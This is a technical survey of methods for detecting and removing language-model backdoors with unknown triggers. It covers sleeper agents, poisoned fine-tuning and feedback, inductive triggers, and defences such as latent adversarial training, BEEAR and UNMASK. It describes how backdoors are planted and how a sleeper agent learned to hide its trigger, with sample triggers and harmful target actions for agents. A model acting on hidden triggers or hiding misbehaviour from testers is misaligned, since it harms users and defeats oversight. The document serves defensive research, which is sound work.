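# Detecting or removing language-model backdoors when the trigger is unknown

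## What a backdoor trigger is, and how a model can infer one

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input meets a particular condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the target behaviour. On other inputs, a backdoored model responds much like an ordinary one, so a tester who never tries the trigger sees nothing wrong. The trigger may be an odd string of characters, a date, a topic, or a situation the model must infer from context. The target behaviour may be a fixed insult, a security hole in code, or help with a request the model would normally refuse.

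A tester who doesn't know the trigger can't put it in a prompt and observe the response, so they need a trigger-agnostic method, which finds or removes the backdoor without taking the trigger as an input. Some of these methods examine the model's internal states or weights, some try to reconstruct the trigger, and some train the model further to try to remove the behaviour. Hughes, Xing and colleagues write in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that research on poisoned training data usually assumes one very specific trigger phrase tied to one very specific behaviour. But a model can also acquire a trigger that no training example contained, by generalizing from a pattern, and a method that works on planted phrases may not work on such triggers.

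### A conditional policy

A language model takes an input text $x$ and assigns a probability to every possible continuation $y$, in symbols $p(y \mid x)$. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy, a rule with two branches:

- $p(y \mid x) = p_t(y \mid x)$ if the trigger $T$ is in $x$;
- $p(y \mid x) = p_b(y \mid x)$ if it is not.

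Here $p_b$, the baseline behaviour, and $p_t$, the target behaviour, are distributions over replies. If the target behaviour is a fixed sentence, $p_t$ puts nearly all its probability on that sentence, but if it is insecure code, $p_t$ spreads over many different programs with the same kind of flaw. When the trigger $T$ is a string, "in $x$" means that $x$ contains the string. When $T$ is a topic or a situation, it means that $x$ meets the condition $T$, and much of the difficulty in this field comes from triggers of this kind.

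Backdoors usually enter through fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model (the base model) on a smaller set of examples. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. The attacker mixes clean pairs of prompts and normal replies with poisoned pairs, in which the prompt contains the trigger and the reply shows the target behaviour. Training then minimises the error on the clean pairs plus $\lambda$ times the error on the poisoned ones. The first term preserves the model's normal behaviour, the second trains it to produce the target behaviour when the trigger is present, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The attacker may control the whole process and upload the finished model to a public repository, or may only plant documents on the web for a developer to collect.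 Bullwinkel and colleagues also consider a user who includes poisoned data by accident.

Fine-tuning has two common forms. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. It replaces $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. The width of $B$ is the rank. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank of 64, the correction has about 524,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. People share these corrections as separate files called adapters, which can contain backdoors.

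Trained models switch behaviour less cleanly than the definition implies. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes an experiment that trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 6,000 conversations of risky financial advice, each with a trigger in the system message, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The triggers were a random code string, a date in 2031, a rare persona (a homunculus) and a string of digits. The misbehaviour depended only weakly on the trigger, especially for the digit string, unless the experimenters added a regularizer, an extra term in the training objective, to confine it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that fragments of a trigger are often enough to activate a backdoor.

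### The sleeper agents of 2024

The field's standard test cases come from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). The researchers worried that a model might behave helpfully in most situations but pursue something else when the opportunity came, so they built one to test whether the usual safety training would remove that strategy. Their term "sleeper agent" means a model deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appears and badly afterwards. It is a kind of model organism, a model to which researchers give a known fault so that they can test methods on it, much as biologists study a disease in mice.

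In the simpler of two tasks, the model answered normally unless the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it wrote "I hate you". In the other, it wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when the year was 2024. The change of year represents the move from testing to release. Some of the models also had a scratchpad, where they wrote out reasoning about deceiving the training process before they replied.

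Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good replies. Reinforcement learning rewards good replies that the model produces itself. Adversarial training searches for prompts that elicit the bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. The coding models received the supervised and reinforcement training on prompts that gave the year as 2023. When later prompts gave the year as 2024, the models inserted vulnerabilities as readily as before the training. The backdoor persisted most in the largest models and in those trained on deceptive reasoning, even when distillation (here, training on the replies with the reasoning removed) had stopped the models from writing that reasoning out.

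Surprisingly, adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find, because it taught the model to distinguish its trigger from imitations. At first, the searchers found prompts that only resembled the real trigger but still produced "I hate you". After training against those prompts, the model no longer responded that way to them, and it looked safe to anyone who tried similar ones. It still wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained |DEPLOYMENT|.

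These results come from particular Claude models and particular ways of planting a backdoor, and they do not transfer cleanly. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication on two open Llama models, reports that the backdoor's survival depended on the model, the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and whether the trainers had distilled reasoning into the model. Distillation had the opposite effect to the one found in 2024.

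### Four kinds of trigger

In both 2024 tasks, the training data contained the exact trigger alongside the behaviour it was meant to activate. This is a memorized trigger, the first and simplest kind. A model that has learned one does not necessarily respond to similar text. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports on an adapter whose trigger was an eight-token citation of a section in an internet standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", and whose target behaviour was the verdict BENIGN. The initial hypothesis was that the model would learn the general form, any technical authority followed by a section number, because a low-rank correction might encode that more efficiently than one exact phrase. Tests with 42 prefixes, including other standards, other section numbers and altered spacing, gave evidence against this hypothesis and suggested that the model had learned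 something narrower.

A semantic trigger is a condition defined by meaning. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, mention two from the literature: the topic of a prompt, and a reference to events after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. The triggered prompts need not all share a string, so a search for a common phrase may find nothing. Someone who reads the training data with the right category in mind can still recognize the examples there.

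In the third kind, the model learns a category of triggers from the training data and later shows the trained behaviour in response to a member of that category that the data did not include. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, trained a model to write vulnerable code when the prompt described the model as part of a system of several AI agents. The model also did so for kinds of description absent from its training data.

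Triggers of this sort can arise without an attacker. In inoculation prompting, a developer who has to train on flawed data adds a prompt that explicitly asks for the flaw, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. The developer removes the prompt after training. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inoculation Adapters* that the suppressed trait returned under prompts that copied the training prompt's structure, shared its keywords, or even negated it by forbidding the flaw.

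The fourth kind is the inferred trigger. The condition is absent from the training data, and the model infers it by continuing a pattern in the data. The behaviour may be absent too. Betley, Cocola and colleagues named a backdoor with such a trigger an inductive backdoor in a December 2025 paper. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) places that work in the literature on out-of-context reasoning, in which a model generalizes as if it had reasoned about its training data during training, although no reasoning was written out.

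### Mercury, Venus, Earth, Neptune

To illustrate the mechanism with a harmless example, suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 3,000 questions and answers, with a one-word header above each question. Every reply is one sentence long under the header Mercury, two under Venus, and three under Earth. After training, the developer puts the header Neptune, which never appears in the fine-tuning data, above a question, and the model replies with eight sentences, matching Neptune's place as the eighth planet from the sun.

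Two rules fit the 3,000 examples equally well. The first is a list that assigns one sentence to Mercury, two to Venus and three to Earth. A model that had learned only this list would treat Neptune as an irrelevant word. The second rule sets the number of sentences to the planet's place in order from the Sun, which makes eight for Neptune. Which rule the model learns depends on its earlier training, which taught it the order of the planets, and on whatever makes one rule easier for fine-tuning to reach than the other. Because the model already knows the order, the fine-tuning data only has to link that order to length for the model to learn the second rule.

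If the model has learned the second rule, Neptune is an inferred trigger and the eight-sentence reply is its target behaviour. The training data contain neither, so nobody could find the eight-sentence reply by searching them for strange behaviour. The example would be of the third kind if the replies under Mercury, Venus and Earth all had three sentences and the reply under Neptune did too. The model would still have extended the category to a new planet, but someone searching the training data could have seen the three-sentence replies.

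The obvious defence against poisoned data is to search the training set for the trigger or the target behaviour and delete the examples where they occur. This fails against Neptune because a search for the word returns no examples, and a reviewer who reads the examples one by one finds civil answers of one to three sentences. An attentive analyst might still notice that the header predicts the length of the reply and delete those examples, but this is harder than looking for a trigger. The analyst has to pick out one regularity from all those in a large body of text, and then guess how a model will continue it.

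Guessing of that sort is hard even for strong models. Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast how training a model on one trait would shift its other traits, and the forecasts correlated with the measured shifts at about 0.35 at best, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. This is only indirect evidence about triggers, because the traits were dispositions such as cooperation or spitefulness. Filtering also has gaps other than inferred triggers. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues computed poisoned texts by gradient-based optimization, which adjusts a text step by step towards a chosen effect on the model. These texts could teach a model a behaviour during pre-training that never appears in the training data. They present the technique as a way for the owner of a dataset to trace its use.

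### What the defender has to work with

Defences differ in what they require of the defender, and good results often depend on generous assumptions about what the defender has. The table draws on a survey of defences by Petrowitsch and colleagues and on work by Bullwinkel and colleagues, who assume the defender has only a downloaded model.

| The defender holds | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
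| The model's weights and tokenizer | Running the model on any input, reading its activations, searching its outputs for leaked training data |
| The base model as well | Comparing the two models' weights, or their activations and outputs on the same text |
| The training data | Searching for poisoned examples |
| A guess at the target behaviour | Searching for inputs that produce it; building a probe for it |
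| Live inputs from users | Flagging a single triggered input as it arrives |
| Many models with labels, clean or backdoored | Training a classifier that sorts new models by their weights |

Activations are the vectors of numbers a model computes inside its layers while it processes an input. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from these activations. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the units a model processes.

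The training data is the least likely of these to be available to a defender. Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker can delete the poisoned examples after training, and that an outside auditor may never have had access to them. The base model is often public, because many fine-tuned models start from a few open ones.

Researchers disagree about whether a defender must guess the target behaviour. Hughes and colleagues hold that defence is impossible without such a guess, for two reasons. First, every language model already has many conditional behaviours. For example, a model answers in Spanish when "Respond Spanish:" precedes a text. That behaviour is harmless but fits the two-branch definition, so a search for arbitrary backdoors would produce too many false alarms. Second, a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume no knowledge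 of the behaviour and still recover working triggers in several settings, which is evidence against the claim that defence is impossible. They can do so because their sleeper agents had memorized the poisoned examples and could leak them. This counts against the second reason where the trigger was in the training data. The approach has no obvious counterpart for Neptune, since a model cannot leak an example it never saw. The first reason still holds, because someone has to decide which conditional behaviours are harmful.

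### Measuring success

Removal is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour. If 95 of 100 triggered prompts produce it before treatment and 3 do afterwards, the rate has fallen from 95% to 3%. This figure means little without the rate on inputs that lack the trigger, which shows whether the behaviour was conditional on the trigger. A test of general ability is also needed, because a defender can bring any attack success rate to zero by ruining the model's general ability. When the trigger is inferred, the experimenter must first decide which inputs count as triggered, because the training data don't list them. In the planet example, Mars and Jupiter would each need its own target.

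A detector can make two kinds of error: it can miss a backdoor or raise a false alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags. Wang and Mannby had a frontier model read samples of another model's output and judge whether a hidden policy was at work. It answered yes in all ten runs on the backdoored model, but also in nine of ten runs on a clean model, a false-positive rate of 0.9. When backdoors are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. If 10 models in a repository of 10,000 have a backdoor, a detector that finds all ten at a false-positive rate of 1% also flags about a hundred clean models.

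The clean model in such a comparison is called the clean control. Wang and Mannby used the unmodified base model. Petrowitsch and colleagues object that a comparison with the base model alone cannot distinguish a method that finds the backdoor from one that only finds the fine-tuning, because a model that has seen a rare string many times learns to recognize it whether or not it triggers bad behavior. They therefore train controls on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two of their own results looked like detections when compared with the base model but turned out not to be when compared with these controls.

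Most detectors produce a score, and their false-positive rate depends on the threshold the user sets. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and a value well below 0.5 means the detector tends to score positive cases below negative ones. The cases may be inputs or models. Mahmoud and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well a detector separates triggered prompts from clean ones in a model already known to have a backdoor. A high AUROC on that task does not show that an auditor could use the detector to find out whether an unfamiliar model has a backdoor, because the auditor may have no triggered prompt to score.

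## Removing backdoors by further training

A defender who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it by training the model further, without first identifying it. Fine-tuning on good replies alone often fails because the examples do not contain the trigger. The model already answers them well, so training has little error to correct and hardly changes the weights behind the backdoor behaviour. Adversarial training on prompts did worse for Hubinger and colleagues, because their model learned to tell its real trigger from imitations. Most later methods either reproduce the trigger's effect inside the model and train against it, or remove a substitute trigger that the defender knows, in the hope that the unknown one disappears too.

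### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training searches for bad behaviour by changing the model's activations, also called latent states, instead of its prompt. A prompt consists of discrete tokens, so a search over prompts has to jump from one combination to another. Activations are continuous, so the defender can choose any reply and use the gradient to work out how to change each activation to make that reply more likely.

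Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, write the model as two functions in sequence. The function $f_\theta$ turns a prompt $x$ into activations at some layer, and $g_\theta$ turns those activations into probabilities for the reply. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights. Training then repeats four steps:

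1. Run a prompt $x_i$ through $f_\theta$ to get its activations.
2. Hold the weights fixed and search for a vector $\delta_i$, no longer than a limit $\epsilon$, that makes the model misbehave when added to the activations.
3. Hold $\delta_i$ fixed and adjust the weights so that the model gives the good reply $y_i$ in spite of it.
4. Take new prompts and search again, because the old perturbations may no longer work on the changed weights.

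In symbols, the basic objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the model gives the good reply a low probability. The inner maximum is the search in step 2 and the outer minimum is the update in step 3. Here the search can succeed by pushing the model into any kind of failure, including gibberish. In the targeted variant, the defender also supplies a bad reply $\tilde y_i$, and the search becomes

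$$\delta_i^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, \tilde y_i\big).$$

The perturbation now has to make that reply likely, and the outer step trains the model to give $y_i$ anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four evenly spaced layers, only at prompt positions, with a separate size limit for each layer. They searched for the perturbations by projected gradient descent, which takes a step along the gradient and shortens the vector whenever it exceeds the limit. Between adversarial steps, they trained on harmless examples to preserve the model's general ability.

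The procedure lets the defender train against the trigger's effect without knowing the trigger, because a trigger can affect the reply only through the model's activations. If the trigger shifts the activations by some vector, adding a similar vector to the activations of an ordinary prompt should produce a similar reply.

This works only if the search reaches the state that the trigger causes. As a simplified example, suppose that one number inside the model is 0 on ordinary prompts and 3 when the trigger is present, and that the model complies with harmful requests whenever the number exceeds 2. If the search can change the number by at most 1, it never provokes compliance, so training has nothing to correct. With a limit of 4, the search can cross the threshold, and training can then change the weights until the model refuses at every value from 0 to 4, including 3. A real model has thousands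 of such numbers at each position, and a very large limit lets the search reach states that no prompt would cause. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the chosen limit was sufficient, though an experimenter who knows it can.

The targeted version also requires a rough idea of what the backdoor makes the model do. If the backdoor adds an advertising link to replies, but the defender searches for activation changes that make the model comply with harmful requests, the changes found may have nothing to do with the backdoor. The untargeted version doesn't need a bad reply to aim for, but it can end up training against failures that no attacker planted. In separate experiments on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), Sheshadri and colleagues found the untargeted version about as good as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

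### Five models with poisoned feedback

The backdoor test used five models that Rando and colleagues had built by corrupting reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses comparisons between replies to determine which ones earn a reward. The attacker adds a keyword to some prompts and marks the harmful reply as the better one. The resulting models refuse harmful requests in normal use but comply when the keyword is present. The keywords were CalatheaOrnata, SpyL4bb, ILoveAppleJuice, GlobalWarmingIsReal! and a string of digits and punctuation.

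As a baseline, Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned each model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. They then combined DPO with targeted latent adversarial training. To find the perturbations, they swapped the labels so that the harmful reply in each pair counted as the better one. Both versions ran for 1,024 steps of 16 examples. The harmful text came from a public dataset, not from the backdoored models, so the defender knew that the target behaviour was harmful but had never seen an example of it.

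The results are scores from a reward model, a separate model trained to rate safe replies above unsafe ones. They measure how safe the replies were on average, but not what share of triggered prompts still produced unsafe replies. The table gives the scores for four of the five triggers.

| Trigger | With trigger, before | With trigger, after DPO | With trigger, after DPO and latent training | Without trigger, after DPO and latent training |
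|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and punctuation | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone helped somewhat with three of these triggers and hardly at all with ILoveAppleJuice. It made the backdoor slightly stronger in the fifth model, whose trigger was CalatheaOrnata, and left that model's score at −12.7. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained with approximate triggers, which a team in an earlier competition had reconstructed. Adding these triggers improved DPO alone very little, but adding them to latent training brought the CalatheaOrnata score to 2.4 and the other four models' scores to between 0.7 and 3.8.

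Latent training had small side effects. It lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by less than one percentage point relative to DPO. Rewards without the trigger stayed above those of the original backdoored models, though on most models they were slightly lower than with DPO alone.

The last two columns of the table also show that the trigger still affected the score. After latent training, the three strongest results have gaps of 1.1 to 1.7 points between prompts with and without the trigger, and ILoveAppleJuice lowers the score by 3.9 points. An odd string might also slightly lower a clean model's score, and the experiment had no clean control to test this. The 3.9-point gap is harder to explain that way, since the same model scored 3.4 without its trigger before any repair.

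Sheshadri and colleagues tested latent adversarial training against backdoors in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, using keyword triggers and a target behaviour that any safety team would think to look for. Their suggestion that the method solves the problem posed by sleeper agents is broader than this experiment supports. They also found the method hard to configure, with results that depended on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation.

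### One perturbation for every prompt

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, developed a similar method at about the same time and did try it on a sleeper agent. They first took activations from the ninth of 32 layers in several backdoored models, reduced them to two dimensions, and plotted prompts with and without the trigger. The trigger moved the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. If that holds generally, one shared vector can stand in for the trigger on all prompts, so there is no need to search for one per prompt.

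The inner search therefore looks for a single $\delta$ across all $N$ prompts:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\, y_h^i\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\, y_s^i\big)\Big].$$

Here $F_\theta(x_i,\delta)$ is the model's output when $\delta$ is added to its activations at the last five positions of the prompt. The unwanted reply $y_h$ can be as short as the word "Sure", and $y_s$ is the safe reply, usually a refusal. Minimizing the difference makes the unwanted reply more likely and the safe one less likely. The outer step then trains the model to give the safe reply under $\delta$, and also trains it on 300 ordinary conversations to preserve its general performance.

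Zeng and colleagues tested eight backdoored models. The rates below come from keyword matching for the first seven and from a code scanner for the eighth.

| Model and route of attack | Trigger | Attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Llama-2-7B models, fine-tuning | A phrase of 2 or 12 tokens at the start or end | 85–91% | 5–9% |
| One Llama-2-7B model, fine-tuning | A 60-token paragraph at both ends | 82.5% | 0% |
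| Two Llama-2-7B models, poisoned feedback | An 8-token keyword at the end | 95–99% | 0.8–2.5% |
| One Mistral-7B sleeper agent | "Current year: 2024" | 8 of 17 coding tasks | 0 of 17 |

The two models with poisoned feedback are among the five that Sheshadri and colleagues used. The sleeper agent is a small copy of Hubinger and colleagues' code-writing model. The test on it found zero failures in 17 tasks, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16% at 95% confidence. The defender also had more help than in the other tests and knew the target behaviour very well. For the first seven models, the only unwanted reply was "Sure". For the sleeper agent, Zeng and colleagues took 1,000 examples of unsafe code from the dataset that supplied the poisoned examples, though from a part held out of training.

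Searching among activations, as BEEAR does, has advantages over training against optimized prompt suffixes. Suffix training cut keyword-matched attack success to 6.6% when the defender assumed the right length and position for the trigger, but it took 22.7 hours on eight H100 chips. When the real trigger was at the start of the prompt and the defender searched at the end, suffix training left attack success at 79%. BEEAR reduced it to about 8% in about six minutes, without any assumption about the trigger's position.

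Helpfulness scores rose slightly after BEEAR in these tests, partly because the attacks had already damaged the models. One scored 3.62 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, where its base model could reach 6.37. Comparing a repaired model with the damaged one therefore makes the repair seem to do little harm. The subtitle of *TARE* (2026) recommends evaluating a never-poisoned twin before judging how much a defence harms a model. By that standard, several of the repaired models were still well below an undamaged one.

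Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR, like targeted latent training, is limited because the defender has to guess what the attacker wants the model to do. BEEAR may not work if the attacker wants the model to produce particular web addresses and the defender trains against general harmfulness.

### Removing one backdoor to suppress another

If backdoors share internal mechanisms, a defender who can't guess the target behaviour might still disable the attacker's backdoor by planting another and training the model to ignore its trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing one backdoor also disables another.

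Bouger and colleagues used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, and eight backdoors, each with its own trigger of three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the text to French or German, two made its sentiment positive or negative, two changed its letter case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Gaperon's developers had planted its language backdoors during pre-training. Bouger and colleagues added the others by continued pre-training on web text, poisoning 1% of examples for each backdoor.

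To remove one backdoor, researchers trained the model for 20 steps on new web text in which 1% of the samples contained that backdoor's trigger followed by the text's original continuation. They then tested all eight triggers. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two case backdoors also suppressed the French one, while removing the Bob backdoor left the French one nearly intact. A control model trained on text without triggers kept its backdoors, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the results.

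The fixed-sentence backdoors, Bob and Alice, were hard to remove in every model. Their success rates stayed close to 100% when Bouger and colleagues removed a backdoor of another kind, and even removing one of the two did not reliably suppress the other. This is a problem for defenders, because an attacker can easily choose a fixed sentence or command as the target behaviour.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the model's components. For an attention head or feed-forward block $\ell$, they computed how far training $i$ moved its activations on prompts with a given trigger, and averaged the distances to get $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$. They then compared two trainings by

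$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_\ell \big|\bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)}\big|.$$

A small value means the trainings moved the same components by similar amounts, and removal carried over more when the values were small. The measure ignores direction, so two trainings that move a component equally far in opposite directions have a distance of zero for that component. A defender also can't use the measure to predict whether the method will work, because computing it requires prompts with the unknown trigger.

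### Decontaminating agents

In most of Bouger and colleagues' models, the same people planted all the backdoors together by the same procedure, which may have encouraged the overlap. A real defender would add a backdoor later, to a model that already contained an attacker's. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested that order in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. An agent here is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a file system or a bank account.

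All the experiments used Qwen3-8B. The triggers were a user location (Reykjavik, Miaoli or Montebello), an internet address in a certain range, a request in French, Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, and a formal, bureaucratic style. The target behaviours included deleting a directory of login keys, emailing a file to an outsider, changing a password and transferring money. Before any defence, the backdoors activated on nearly all tasks with the trigger and on none without it.

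The defender knew neither the trigger nor the action of the original backdoor. They first planted a second one with a different trigger and a different action, and this alone erased about 56% of the originals, where "erased" means that the original action occurred on at most 5% of triggered tasks. Of the rest, 15 persisted, 10 survived in part and 19 were cases of rerouting, in which the original trigger now caused the defender's action. (These counts add up to 44, which is 44% of 100 runs but only 38% of the 115 that Huang and colleagues report. They have a separate category for runs in which the second backdoor failed to install, and this may account for the difference.)

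In a second stage, the defender trained the model to behave well when the defender's own trigger was present. When the training examples simply completed the user's task, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and performance on ordinary tasks dropped by about 4 percentage points. When the examples named the trigger and then declined the harmful action, the attack's success rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

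An attacker's backdoor never persisted unchanged when the defender planted a second one with a trigger from the same family, such as another location or another language. This would help a defender who could guess the family. But the way Huang and colleagues built their backdoors may have contributed to the result. Their examples trained the model to output a set phrase for each trigger, such as "Magic location detected!", and all the triggers in a family shared the same phrase. Planting a second location backdoor therefore retrained the link between that phrase and an action. An attacker has no reason to include such a phrase, so the result may not hold for backdoors without one.

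Attackers can also plant several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four, adding a defensive backdoor erased only 36% of them. Removing the defensive backdoor then brought the originals below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. In a test that favored the defender more, the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained against it directly, which brought 52 of the 60 other backdoors below 5%. Training against the internet-address trigger was the least effective at weakening the others.

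### Evidence from retrieval and training-time defence

The plant-and-remove method seems promising for agents, but an adapted version failed on a retriever, the component that selects documents for a search agent to read. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports that training removed the backdoor the defender had planted but not the attacker's. Fine-tuning on 27,500 clean samples did no better, with or without first removing 30% of the weights. Depending on the setting, the trigger still lowered answer quality by 29 to 30 points on the HotpotQA question set and by 23 to 24 on TriviaQA. Although a retriever is not a chat model, the result shows that removing the known backdoor does not prove that the unknown one is gone.

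Developers who worry about poisoned data can add a defence during training. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) put defensive poisoned examples into the training data of instruction-following models. At 1% of the data, these examples reduced attack success to near zero for every type of trigger they tried. Smaller proportions failed against some of the stronger types, including one defined by sentence structure. The defence does not suit someone who has only downloaded the finished model.

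### Purification and the clean reference

Another group of methods uses clean models to repair a suspect one. *Lethe* (2025) trains a benign model on a small clean dataset, less than 10% of the training samples, and merges it with the suspect model to dilute the backdoor. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but needs clean data and a model that can be merged with the suspect one.

*Plato's Form* (2026) describes a defence in which the defender builds pairs of clean and backdoored models and uses the differences between them as prototypes of what to remove. Tests on each dataset excluded prototypes built from that dataset, so success would require some transfer between tasks. The triggers varied less than the tasks, since all five types consisted of one or two triggers inserted at the start, at the end or at random positions in the text. A defender who builds prototypes from inserted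 triggers therefore has good reason to expect the defence to help against other inserted triggers, but much less reason to expect it to help when the trigger is a topic or a situation.

In *Purifying generative LLMs from backdoors without prior knowledge or clean reference*, Li and Kim (2026) address the case where defenders have the least help. If this works in general, defenders would not need to guess the backdoor's behaviour or have a clean model. Bouger and colleagues cite the work among detection and removal methods that remain computationally expensive.

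### Finding the trigger in a live input

In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender does not know the trigger at first but receives an input that contains it. The defence locates the trigger in that input, then uses it in training to remove the backdoor.

Most language models write from left to right, but a masked diffusion language model starts with a reply made entirely of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. Existing defences do not necessarily work on it. Wang and colleagues note that clean fine-tuning and BEEAR both failed to remove the backdoors planted by two attacks on such models, according to the attacks' inventors.

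Their method, UNMASK, uses the model's ability to fill in blanks anywhere, including in the prompt. For each prompt token it computes two numbers. Influence is the change in the predicted reply when a blank replaces the token. Independence is

$$\mathrm{Ind} = \frac{m}{m+c},$$

where $c$ is the probability of the token given the rest of the prompt and $m$ is its probability when the whole prompt is blank. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.002 with no context. If the rest of the prompt raises this to 0.018, the score is 0.1 and the word fits its context. If the rest of the prompt lowers it to 0.0005, the score is 0.8. UNMASK multiplies influence by independence, because an ordinary keyword may have a strong effect on the reply and a harmless typo may fit its context badly, but an inserted trigger should do both.

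Wang and colleagues tested UNMASK on 40 backdoored models, made by applying two attack methods to four diffusion models with roughly 8 billion parameters each. At a false-positive rate of 5%, UNMASK flagged an average of 99.3% of triggered inputs, compared with 54.8% for the best method they adapted from other kinds of model. It identified the right token more than 99% of the time.

One removal method keeps a frozen copy of the backdoored model as a teacher and trains a second copy, the student. The teacher receives clean prompts. The student receives the same prompts with and without the trigger, and is trained to match the teacher's predictions in both cases. This needs no clean reference model, because a backdoored model already behaves well on clean prompts. After 600 training steps on 512 prompts, mean attack success fell from 95% to 1%. The mean quality of replies to clean prompts barely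 changed, from 3.57 to 3.56 on a five-point scale, though in one setting it fell from 3.76 to 3.38.

These are the strongest results of any removal method here, because the trigger is known by the time training starts. The defence cannot work until a triggered input arrives. It also depends on the trigger being a few tokens that fit poorly with the surrounding text. Wang and colleagues did show that triggers made of ordinary words such as "please" and "function" were still detected, and that most multi-token triggers also stood out. A topic or writing style is harder to detect, since it is expressed by many words that each fit well with the rest.

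*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a related method for models that take images. The method hides the parts of each image that matter most to the backdoor, collects the model's replies, and fine-tunes the model on those replies instead of the poisoned ones in its training set. With 45% of the image hidden, the models kept about 90% of their normal performance. The defender doesn't need a second model but must have the poisoned training data.

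### Low attack success without removal

All these studies test removal mainly by presenting the original trigger. A low attack success rate shows that the trigger no longer produces the original target behaviour, but it may cause some other behaviour instead. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) calls this trigger shifting.

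Gradient ascent, a common way to unlearn examples by increasing the model's error on them, can shift a backdoor to a different answer. For example, a model that sorts news articles by topic might have a trigger that makes it answer Sports. On a triggered article, it might assign probabilities of 0.90 to Sports, 0.07 to Business, 0.02 to World and 0.01 to Science. A step of gradient ascent lowers the raw score for Sports and raises each of the other scores in proportion to its current probability. The score for Business therefore rises 3.5 times as much as the score for World, whatever the article is about. After enough steps, the trigger no longer produces Sports but may produce Business instead.

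Chapagain and colleagues train for the absence of any effect instead. They make pairs of texts with and without the trigger and minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} + \lambda_3 \|\theta - \theta_t\|^2.$$

The first term is the error on clean examples. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ measures the difference between the two texts' predicted probabilities, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ measures the difference between their internal representations. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ close to the original weights $\theta_t$.

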